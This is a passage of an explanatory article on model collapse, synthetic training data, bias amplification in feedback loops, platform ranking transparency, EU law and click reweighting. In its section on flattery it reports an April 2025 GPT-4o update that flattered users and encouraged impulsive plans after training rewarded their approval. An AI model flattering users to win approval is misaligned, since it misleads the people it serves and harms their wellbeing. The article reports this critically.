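Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when successive models train on their predecessors' output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. It attributes most of the error to sampling, and the rest to models that are too simple for the data or imperfectly trained.

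Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Further training on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. At 34, the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing among 34 equally likely next words. For each stretch of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, the model then generated the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The team trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process for nine generations.

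When models trained without any of the original text, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly, but those models also made twice as many passes over their training data. In one example, the models continued a passage about medieval church towers. The first model wrote about church architecture, and the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

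Later generations produced a larger share of sequences to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with a small share that it would hardly ever have produced. They were therefore losing rare material and also learning new errors.

Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search favours what is already common, so it may have caused some of the decline. Repetition alone does not explain the decline, because perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment when the team penalised repeated phrases.

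### Keeping the old data

In the bell-curve example and in the harsher version of the Wikipedia experiment, each new dataset replaces the old one. On the web, old pages mostly remain when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases by training series of small language models on short children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, prediction error rose with every generation. When the team added each model's stories to the earlier ones, error stayed level or fell over five generations.

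The models in the second group also had more data, so the researchers ran a check with a synthetic dataset that grew just as large but excluded the original stories. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so keeping the originals mattered in itself. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed starting point, not of human writing in particular.

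A simplified calculation explains why keeping old data helps. Suppose that each round estimates a single average from datasets of equal size, and that the sampling error of one dataset adds one unit of squared error. If each dataset replaces the last, the units add up, and the expected error after n rounds is n. If the datasets accumulate, the newest makes up 1/i of the data in round i. It centres on the current estimate, so only its sampling error moves the estimate, and only 1/i as far. The squared error therefore grows by 1/i²:

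1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

| Rounds | New data replace old | Replacement, with ever larger synthetic datasets | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Grows forever | Grows forever, slowly | 1.64 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for linear regression. The Pólya urn is similar, since old balls stay in it and the share of each colour settles. Synthetic data still does harm under this limit, because a researcher who had stopped after the first round would have an error of only 1.

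The results for images were less reassuring than those for text. In a series of models trained on photographs of faces, replacing the photographs with generated images led to nearly identical faces. Adding generated images to the photographs slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. *Collapse or Thrive*, a later comparison of three ways of using synthetic data, again found collapse under replacement in every setting it tested, including further training of a language model.

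### Eight meanings of collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some refer to average error and others to the loss of rare data or the appearance of invented data. In one experiment with generated faces, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because error had stopped rising.

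The bell-curve theorem in Shumailov and colleagues' paper combines two of these meanings. It proves that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because rare cases are lost. The expected distance is also an average over all possible runs, and in almost every run the mean eventually stops moving because the variance has become so small.

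Schaeffer and colleagues also ask how long collapse would take. If a model simply copies the frequencies in its data, the expected number of rounds until only one outcome remains is proportional to

number of data points × entropy of the original data

where entropy measures variety. With 100 data points and two equally common outcomes, a standard approximation gives about 139 rounds. The web holds perhaps a quadrillion tokens of text, so on this model humanity could train trillions of models before noticing a total collapse.

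Rare material could disappear much sooner. Suppose a fact appears on ten pages, and in each round a random resample of the same size replaces the entire web. After about 27 rounds, the fact has a 50% chance of being gone, however large the web is. Real web pages do not vanish like this, so the example exaggerates the speed, but it shows why minority languages and obscure local history may be at risk even if total collapse is far off.

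Schaeffer and colleagues accept this distinction. They expect no catastrophic rise in average error as long as synthetic data accumulate alongside human data, but they expect models to lose some rare data, which would disproportionately harm some groups of people. Schaeffer also co-led the experiments with accumulating data, so the two papers are not independent.

### Conditions that decide the outcome

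Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that models trained on their own output can avoid collapse under some conditions and can collapse under others. They study models fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the settings that make the observed data most probable. Each round adds as many synthetic samples as there were human samples at the start, so after 100 rounds only about 1% of the data are human. If the model's output changes smoothly with its settings, and a few other standard conditions hold, the error stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of rounds. The number of samples needed per round grows only very slowly with the number of rounds.

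Without those conditions, keeping the human data may not help. Barzilai and Shamir construct cases in which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though all the human data is kept. They designed these cases to break the guarantee and believe that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. Their result refutes the claim that accumulating data always prevents collapse, but it does not show that language models are about to fail.

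*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a result called strong model collapse as a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. By analogy, suppose a survey measures something that is true of 50% of people, but 0.1% of its records come from a faulty source that always answers yes. The estimate then approaches 50.05%, however many records the survey collects. With 1,000 records, the typical sampling error is 1.6 percentage points, which hides the 0.05-point bias. With a million, the sampling error is as small as the bias, and further records improve the estimate little.

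The survey stops improving when it is very close to the truth, so a model can stop improving and still be good. Barzilai and Shamir also note that this theory covers a single round of training with labels from a faulty source, not a series of models that learn from each other. The theory is mainly a warning about systematic errors, which more data of the same kind cannot average away.

Repeated training can improve estimates. In simulations in *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), the error ended up below its starting value when the datasets grew fast enough, even though the human share of the data shrank rapidly. The amount of human data can grow while its share falls. If the dataset in round ten is 1,000 times as large as the first and the human share is a hundredth of what it was, the dataset contains ten times as many human samples.

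Model collapse can widen the range of a model's output instead of narrowing it. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines models that generate data by removing noise step by step, a common method for images. When only 10% of the training data in each round were fresh samples from the original distribution, the output kept spreading out. A developer who checked only for falling variety would have missed this.

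### What companies train on

Frontier models have kept improving while generated text has spread across the web. Their developers disagree on whether to train on it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model whose pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, used 30 trillion tokens and no text generated by language models for use as training data. Microsoft also tried to remove generated text from the pages it collected. The company wanted capabilities "learned from human knowledge, rather than imitations of existing AI models", and did not present the choice as a defence against model collapse.

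*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), published the same month, describes the opposite choice, in which NVIDIA trained its model on about 20 trillion tokens of crawled and synthetic data. In tests on smaller or partly trained models, synthetic and reformatted legal material raised the average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7, and questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles raised accuracy on a test of factual knowledge from 40.2% to 50.2%.

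Another set of synthetic questions raised the score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. NVIDIA had generated that set from the training portions of public question collections, so part of the gain may come from practice with the format. Still, the results show that synthetic text in pre-training does not always make a model worse.

Other developers fall between the two. *The Messy Reality of Scale* (Abdin and McHardy, 2026) reports that synthetic data made up 13% of the pre-training data for Laguna XS.2, a coding model from poolside. DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) presents synthetic data as a way past the diminishing returns from more web text. DatologyAI supplies training data and so has an interest in that conclusion, but it acknowledges that researchers don't understand well what makes synthetic data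 good.

These companies use synthetic data under conditions that the collapse experiments did not include. NVIDIA started from human documents, chose the subjects, and removed duplicates and badly formed questions. A web crawler that picks up an unlabelled chatbot article does none of this. The companies' results are therefore good evidence about selected synthetic data but weaker evidence about accidental contamination. Average test scores can also rise while a model loses rare knowledge that no test covers.

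### When a model always picks the likeliest answer

A model can exaggerate a bias without any of the sampling losses that cause collapse. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) uses the example of photographs of women in healthcare that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Suppose people have labelled 200 of these photographs "nurse" and 100 "doctor", and a model trained on these labels tags 300 more.

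A model that always picks the likeliest label tags all 300 photographs as nurses. The combined dataset then has 500 nurses out of 600, so their share rises from 67% to 83%. If the next model tags another 300 the same way, the share reaches 89%. A model that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share at about 67%. But it mislabels more photographs, so training that rewards accuracy favours always giving the more common answer, as it did with Glickman and Sharot's network for judging faces.

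Many chatbots fall between these extremes. They draw words at random, but a setting called temperature can favour more likely words. At a temperature of 0.5, the model in effect squares the odds, so odds of two to one become four to one, or 80%. A model that learned only from this output and used the same setting would raise the odds to sixteen to one, or 94%. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, lower temperatures also made errors grow faster when synthetic data replaced the original data.

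Collapse and bias amplification can occur separately. Suppose 1% of texts express an unusual opinion, and each model copies the frequencies in a random sample of its predecessor's output. The opinion's share averages 1% across many runs, so there is no consistent bias against it, yet it eventually disappears in 99 out of 100 runs. Larger samples delay this random loss. But a model that always picks the most likely answer removes the opinion immediately in every run, even with unlimited data.

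Taori and Hashimoto call a model faithful if the bias in its output is close to the bias in its training data. Let δ be the largest difference between the two. If each round adds m examples from people and k from the model, then for all time

increase in bias ≤ (m + k) / m × δ

A difference of one percentage point can grow to at most five points when there are four model-labelled examples for every human one, and to at most two when there are equal numbers. Human data limit this growth because they keep pulling the dataset back towards its original proportions. The formula assumes that those proportions stay the same and that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

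The researchers tested this with image classifiers. In one experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset grew, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the shift.

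Gender labels were much less stable. For activities in which women predominated, such as cooking, people had labelled 70% of the subjects as female, but the first model labelled about 90% as female. Within 16 rounds, that share rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. For activities in which men predominated, the share labelled male also rose. Most of the exaggeration was present in the first model, before its output was used as training data. The feedback loop added only five to seven percentage points, partly because the share was already close to 100%.

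For text, Taori and Hashimoto had a small language model complete sentences over 12 rounds and compared beam search with random sampling. They counted quotation marks because repetitive output tended to contain many. The average number per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling. Beam search completions were less toxic than the original sentences from the start (14.5% were toxic, compared with 23%), and the loop widened this gap by lowering the toxic share to 11.5%.

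The two researchers also found that they could partly fix the problem by training the beam-search model until it had almost memorised its examples. This reduced the final number of quotation marks to 0.8, but it also made the text less coherent and raised the rate of memorised passages from 11% to 25%, which could expose private information. Every output in these experiments entered the next dataset, whereas real users choose which outputs to post, and their choices could weaken or strengthen a bias.

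### Machine-written text in circulation

ChatGPT alone produced about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, by OpenAI's count, or roughly a thousandth of all the words people produce. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of how quickly the human share of text could fall. But most of those words went to individual users and never appeared on a public page.

The marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a public web archive to estimate how many were machine-written. It reported in 2025 that, by late 2024, about as many new articles were written by machines as by people. The study covered only articles and relied on one detector. Graphite also found that machine-written articles were much less common in Google's search results, so their share of new articles overstates how often people read them.

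Search can also favour machine-written text. Sunhao Dai and colleagues compared human passages with versions that language models had rewritten without changing the meaning, and found that neural search models tended to rank the rewritten versions higher. This is compatible with Graphite's result, because commercial search engines also use links and reputation and try to exclude spam. The finding matters most for chatbots that look up documents before answering. If they rank text that resembles their own higher, generated errors can return in new answers within minutes, without any retraining.

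People may also carry a model's language patterns back into human data. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues studied recordings of academic talks and podcasts and found that words ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve", became more common in speech after its release. Some speakers may have read from scripts drafted by a chatbot, but that explanation is less likely for unscripted conversation. The change in vocabulary does not show that people's beliefs changed, but it does mean that transcripts of real people speaking are no longer entirely independent of earlier models.

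### Flattery and locked-in beliefs

Developers also train chatbots on users' reactions to the chatbots' answers, much as platforms use likes to rank feeds. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said the update had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

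OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. Users who enjoy flattery will approve of a flattering model in a trial as well as in the training data, so the trial was not an independent check. The case is strong evidence that rewarding approval can contribute to flattery in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but weaker evidence of how much it contributes, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI broke the loop after users complained about a fault they could see.

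Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with more confidence, and then learn from people who have become more certain. Under their lock-in hypothesis, this cycle could gradually reduce the diversity of beliefs and make false ones permanent. They reproduced the effect in simulations with language models. In records of real conversations, they found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new versions of GPT came out.

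The drops fit the hypothesis, but they could also have occurred because a new version attracted different users, or the same users with different tasks. If more programmers arrive, for example, conversations can become more alike without anyone changing their mind. A drop just after a release could reflect the new model's influence on users, but not the other half of the loop, because the text those users then wrote had not yet trained a later model.

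In laboratory experiments, users' opinions moved towards the side their writing assistant favoured, so it is plausible that models can shift users' beliefs. Nobody has tracked the same beliefs from users into a new model and back to users over several versions. Lock-in also requires that competing models, news and personal experience fail to correct an error, which is a much stronger claim than that diversity falls.

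### Keeping human data and finding the rest

The simplest protection is to keep human data and include it in every round of training. Shumailov and colleagues argue that this gives an advantage to companies that collected web data before chatbots became common. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading laboratories already have such collections. But an archive doesn't contain later events or new expressions, so developers still need recent text. Microsoft trained its model on web pages from as late as September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

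Microsoft AI therefore filtered out machine-written pages. It scored pages with its own detector, looked by hand for sites with large amounts of generated text, and excluded those sites. It did not publish the detector's error rate, which matters because a detector can both miss machine-written pages and wrongly flag human ones. Suppose 40 of every 100 pages are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of human pages. The filter leaves 4 machine-written pages and 57 human ones, which cuts the machine-written share from 40% to under 7%. If the three lost human pages all come from people who write in an unusual way, the filter has removed the kind of rare text it was supposed to protect.

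A developer also needs to know whether a collection of text is contaminated enough to be worth filtering. *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes a method for detecting such contamination and notes that earlier studies described how collapse progresses but gave no test for an unlabelled collection.

Some synthetic data can be useful if developers check it. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites research that found sufficiently effective verification reduced model collapse. Developers can run a generated program and discard it if it fails, but they have no comparable test for a generated description of a village festival. Rare human knowledge is most likely to be lost in such descriptions.

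Provenance marks record where a text came from, so developers do not have to guess. One kind, a watermark, slightly changes how a model chooses words. For example, the model might draw 70% of its words from a secret half of the vocabulary. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from that half, give or take 7. Watermarked text of the same length would contain about 140, a count very unlikely to occur by chance.

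Rewriting weakens this signal, and a mark helps only if the company behind the model adds it and lets others check for it. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies should share the information needed to trace generated text. Taori and Hashimoto also recommend watermarks and better detectors, but these can only keep generated output out of later training data. A model that exaggerates imbalances in its first human dataset will still do so, as happened with the gender labels, unless its developers also make its output match the proportions in that dataset.

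## What companies disclose and what the law makes them disclose

Companies disclose more about how they build ranking systems than about what those systems do. Code and published weights let an outsider check whether a feedback loop could form. To find out whether a loop has amplified a bias, the outsider also needs logs of what the system showed users over several rounds of retraining.

### What X's code shows

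X has published ranking code several times since 2023, with different parts missing each time:

| Release | Fixed weight for each reaction | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | In a separate file | No |
| 2025 update | Placeholders of 0.0 | No |
| January 2026 | No | No |
| May 2026 | No | A small version |
| August 2026 | Yes | A small version |

None of the releases included the training data. In January 2026, X (2026) released what it called "example code" for its ranking model. Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considered the release less transparent than it seemed. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised to repeat the release every four weeks. The next update X lists came 16 weeks later.

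*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the 2025 version of X's code, about 615,000 lines. The audit started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it. At 13 points, working code depended on something X had not published, such as a model, a list or a setting.

Their example is a reply that the system might show to someone who doesn't follow its author. The code multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 for that reason and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves 56% of the original score. But these are default values that X can change on its servers without changing the public code. The original score is even harder to check because it combines 15 predictions from an unpublished model with weights that the code lists as 0.0. Anyone who ran the formula as published would get zero for every post.

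Old code can also mislead readers. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 settings that seemed to be missing but belonged to parts of the 2023 system that X no longer runs. That system multiplied paying subscribers' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 system no longer does this, but its ranking model still takes an author's subscription status as an input. If the old boost brought subscribers more readers and therefore more reactions, a model trained on those reactions could keep favouring subscribers after X removed the boost. The code is consistent with this, but confirming it would require the log and the trained model.

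Researchers can build a working imitation of a system from its published code. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reconstructs part of the 2023 system and tests it with the August 2026 weights, which value a predicted reply at 5, down from 13.5. As with other simulations, the results depend on what the builders assume about users.

The small model that X added in May allows a more direct test of whether arguing with hostile posts leads users to see more of them, a link that the study of X users' values could only infer. An outsider could give the model two invented user histories, identical except that one includes ten replies to hostile posts, and check whether hostile posts score higher with that history. However, X's production model is larger, and X trains it continuously on new reactions, while the released copy stays the same. The test would therefore cover the effect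 of a user's own history on the scores, but not the effect of training on all users' reactions.

Published weights can also go out of date quickly. Twitter had already changed its 2023 file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes, though in July 2026 Musk promised to invite independent reviewers to check, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

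### What the research interfaces return

Research interfaces give access to individual posts, but they have replaced tools that were easier to use. Journalists and researchers could use Meta's CrowdTangle to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram until August 2024, when Meta replaced it with the Meta Content Library, which most news organisations cannot use. In 2023, Twitter restricted access to its data interface and published code for the first time. *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, argued that the code release was worth little compared with the lost data access.

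Bekavac and Mayer measured what the newer interfaces leave out in a separate study, *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). They ran one sock-puppet account on Instagram during the 2024 American election campaign and another on TikTok before the German election of February 2025. The accounts interacted mainly with political content and collected more than 4,000 recommended posts. Researchers could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts through the official interfaces.

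The Instagram figure is already out of date, because it depends on the minimum number of followers that Meta required before it gave researchers full access to an account's posts. Meta has since lowered that number twice:

| Minimum followers | Introduced | Share of the collected posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before the study | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

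The current threshold would exclude only about one post in forty. Other gaps remain, including age-restricted posts, live videos and stories that disappear within a day.

On TikTok, most of the missing quarter may be posts that were no longer on the platform. A week after the collection ended, 76.7% of the posts were still online, close to the share that the interface returned. Only 53.6% of the political posts were still there, compared with 79.2% of the others. Someone who reconstructed the feed from the interface would therefore underestimate how political it had been. At least 7% of the posts that had disappeared had more than a million plays. The data do not show how many TikTok removed and how many their authors deleted or hid.

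The interfaces also leave out information about the posts they return. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 data fields, while the Content Library's interface supplied 100. Some missing fields have names that suggest fact-checks, content warnings or limits on distribution. If a post stops spreading, a researcher without this information cannot tell whether people lost interest or Instagram demoted it.

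Meta's usage limits make it hard for researchers to follow even one person's feed. A user who sees 250 posts a day sees 1,750 a week, but Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, so a researcher who looked up each post separately would fall behind. Meta also limits researchers to 500,000 comments a week. The most discussed post in the sample had about 3.2 million, which would take more than six weeks to collect.

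Removing these limits would help researchers study what people post and what spreads, but it would not give them the exposure log, because the interfaces return only posts and overall counts.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal way to get some of this information. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

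Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Users can learn from this that a feed depends on their past replies, but not how strongly. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), one blogger's reading of X's August code and the law, concludes that neither Article 27 nor the DSA's other public transparency rules require a company to publish source code or a trained model.

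Under Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to areas including elections, public health and minors. The law names the design of recommender systems as a possible cause of these risks. Article 37 requires platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors can see internal documents that outsiders cannot, but their job is to check whether a company has met its legal duties, not to measure how a bias changes over many rounds of retraining. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning that a lack of concrete methods could lead to "audit-washing".

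Article 38 requires large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not use profiling. This option removes the feedback loop that runs through a user's own history, and gives researchers something to compare with the personalised feed. Other feedback loops can remain, because even a list of the most popular videos in a country, which uses nobody's profile, gives more exposure to videos that have already had a lot of it. The option also has little effect if people cannot keep it switched on. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram make a lasting choice of feed, after a complaint that the apps returned them to the profiled one.

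Article 40 gives researchers a right to publicly accessible data, which platforms mostly provide through the interfaces described above. It also lets vetted researchers request data that are not public. The detailed rules for these requests, set out in a delegated act, took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks the project and, if it approves the request, sends it to the platform.

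The examples in the delegated act include individual users' exposure and engagement histories, and the results of a company's tests of new features. A researcher could use these histories to check whether people began arguing with hostile posts before or after a platform showed them more of them. The test results could show what a different ranking would have done, where the company had tried one. A platform can ask regulators to amend a request if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

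Vetted access is too new to judge by its results. In August 2026, Onyx Digital Intelligence still described it as a system "being built". The DSA doesn't mention source code among the data researchers can request, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that rules code out. Their measurements of missing posts concern the separate right to public data, so they don't show whether vetted researchers will get usable exposure logs.

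### The cases against X, TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has acted on both data access and the design of feeds:

| Company | Subject | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding of a breach, October 2025 |
| Meta | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding of a breach, October 2025 |
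| X | Researchers' access to data, advertising records and the paid checkmark | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 |
| TikTok | Addictive design, including endless scrolling | Preliminary finding of a breach, February 2026 |
| X | Recommender systems | Investigation still open in August 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding of a breach, November 2026 |

In a preliminary finding, the Commission sets out its case against a company, which can inspect the evidence and reply before a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

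The November case concerns the feedback loop through a user's own history. The European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that interacting with one kind of content leads TikTok to recommend more of it, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), TikTok's system treats repeated viewing as a sign of interest even when the material may be distressing. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called the case the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

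Sock-puppet audits also found that TikTok's feed quickly adapts to what an account watches, so the Commission's description of the mechanism is well supported. Exposure alone does not establish that users are harmed, but the Commission does not have to measure harm to each user, because its case is that TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risk properly. Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. Requiring these assessments therefore seems to have produced evidence that regulators could use, even though outsiders still cannot inspect the feeds.

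### China and the United States

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms to explain the basic principles of their recommender systems. Platforms must also let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags used to target them. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

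The public register contains only short descriptions, while the regulator receives more detail. The rules also require recommenders to promote "mainstream values". A government with these powers can correct a feedback loop it considers harmful, but it can also use the same information to make a feed favour its own views. Independent researchers have no right to the underlying logs, so they would struggle to tell which it was doing.

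The United States has no general federal law that requires platforms to explain their ranking or share exposure data with researchers. Investigators can demand documents in particular cases, but the First Amendment may limit broader rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that platforms engage in protected expression when they select and order posts according to their own content standards. The Court did not decide whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A law requiring companies to disclose engagement statistics might therefore survive a legal challenge more easily than one requiring them to explain their editorial judgements, but the courts have not settled the question.

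### Restarting TikTok's recommender

Companies rarely announce that they will retrain a major recommender, but one did when TikTok's American business changed ownership in January 2026. A 2024 law had required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up control of that business. A new joint venture, in which ByteDance kept 19.9%, took over responsibility for the American recommender. It said it would retrain, test and update the system on US users' data, and that the software company Oracle would protect the system and review its code.

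Retraining on American data can carry the old recommender's bias into the new model, because the old recommender influenced those data. Suppose it showed one video 900 times and an equally good one 100 times, and 10% of viewers liked each. The log would contain 90 likes for the first and 10 for the second. A new model that counts likes would preserve the first video's nine-to-one advantage even if its weights started from scratch, while one that divides likes by views would score the two equally. The announcement did not cover how the joint venture would correct for past exposure, or whether the new model would start from the old one's weights.

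The accounts people follow and the videos creators make still reflect the old system. So if a feed is biased after retraining, the bias could come from the new model, the old log or the supply of videos.

Outsiders can measure some of the change by running identical sock-puppet accounts in the United States and Canada before and after it. Suppose that political videos rise from 10% to 16% of the American feeds, and from 9% to 12% of the Canadian ones. The extra rise in the United States is

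(16 − 10) − (12 − 9) = 3 percentage points

This removes changes that affect both countries equally, such as a worldwide news event. It does not separate the effects of retraining from those of new moderation rules or news that matters only to Americans. The researchers would also need to know when the new model was deployed, and to have started collecting data before then.

An outage soon after the takeover showed how hard it is to check complaints without internal records. Some users reported that videos critical of the government were getting no views, and California's governor announced a review. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. Either suppression or a power failure could produce a view count of zero. TikTok's server records and exposure logs could show which happened, but Oracle's access to the code does not make those records public.

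### The case for secrecy

Companies argue that spammers would exploit full disclosure. In X's August code, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence, a language model looks for coordinated spam among replies, and fixed rules then confirm or reject its suggestions. A confirmed spam reply gets a score of zero. X left out the model's instructions "to reduce gameability", a reasonable concern, since spammers could rewrite their messages until they passed.

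The code that X did publish shows that this detector ignores threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. A spammer could use this to choose targets. The detector also exempts accounts with government badges and those with high internal reputation scores. People outside X could not have debated these policy choices if the whole detector had stayed secret.

Publishing the weights for ordinary reactions can strengthen the feedback loop by changing what creators do. A creator who reads that a predicted copied link counts 40 times as much as a predicted like might ask viewers to copy the link, even if the video is no better. But many creators and marketers already study what spreads and share advice on how to get more views. Secrecy gives an advantage to those who can afford the most testing, and leaves researchers knowing less than the people trying to exploit the system.

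Privacy justifies restricting access to exposure logs more than it justifies hiding weights. A list of the videos someone watched can reveal their politics, health or sexuality, even without their name. People who delete a post may also reasonably expect it to disappear from research collections. Vetting researchers and using secure computers reduce these risks but do not remove them. Bekavac and Mayer point out that commercial scraping firms routinely collect richer data than platforms allow academics to use, so strict limits on researchers do not by themselves protect the privacy of people who post publicly.

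Disclosure of a company's own practices can protect users' privacy. In their audit of X's code, Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 system could label each post as left, right or neutral and record how many of each a user saw. The recording was off by default. According to a comment in the code, the label did not affect recommendations, and nothing else in the released code contradicted this. Without the release, users could not have known that X had built this feature.

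Companies also treat trained models and ranking settings as trade secrets. A commenter quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) argues that a platform's value lies in its users, so a rival would gain little from copying its code. That argument is weaker for a trained model, which contains what the company has learned from billions of user reactions and could help a rival that already has users.

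Regulators and vetted researchers can examine a company's secrets without publishing them, and some questions can be answered without the model leaving the company. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score posts that differ only in whether the author has a paid checkmark. If the checkmark raised the average score from 0.050 to 0.060, outsiders would know that it gave a 20% advantage without learning how the model worked. Repeating the test after each retraining would show whether that advantage was growing.

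## Correcting the data a ranking system learns from

A platform that suspects that its log preserves an old bias can correct the data without changing the system's objective. It can reweight the recorded reactions or collect reactions to items that the system would otherwise have hidden. Chen and colleagues list reweighting as a remedy for several biases in recorded reactions. For bias that grows through the feedback loop, they list collecting reactions to randomly shown items and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own choices.

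### Weighting clicks by the chance of a view

Propensity weighting counts each recorded reaction in inverse proportion to the chance that the user saw the item. In the earlier example, two equally good posts got 100 and 50 clicks from 1,000 visitors, because everyone looked at the top slot and only half looked at the second. Dividing the clicks by these chances gives:

top slot: 100 / 1 = 100

second slot: 50 / 0.5 = 100

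The site no longer has a reason to prefer the post on top. A better post in the lower slot, with 75 clicks, would get 75 / 0.5 = 150 and move up. For a whole log, the same idea becomes:

corrected error = (1 / number of all pairs) × Σ over logged pairs of (error / chance of appearing in the log)

A user-item pair with a 10% chance of appearing in the data counts ten times when it does appear, so on average it counts once.

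The correction is only as accurate as the estimated chances. The site could measure them by swapping the two posts at random for some visitors and comparing each post's clicks in the two slots. If it instead guessed that 40% of visitors looked at the second slot, it would calculate 50 / 0.4 = 125 and wrongly move the lower post up.

When a post has a small chance of being seen, its corrected click total can be far off even if that chance is estimated correctly. Suppose an equally good post is so far down the page that only 1% of visitors see it, so each click is counted 100 times. Of 1,000 visitors, on average ten see the post and one clicks. The corrected total is right on average, but there is a 37% chance that nobody clicks, which gives a total of 0, and a 26% chance of two or more clicks, which gives a total of at least 200.

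Engineers often limit the damage by clipping, which means setting a maximum weight. This makes the total less erratic but too low:

| Maximum weight | Average corrected total (correct value 100) | Standard deviation | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
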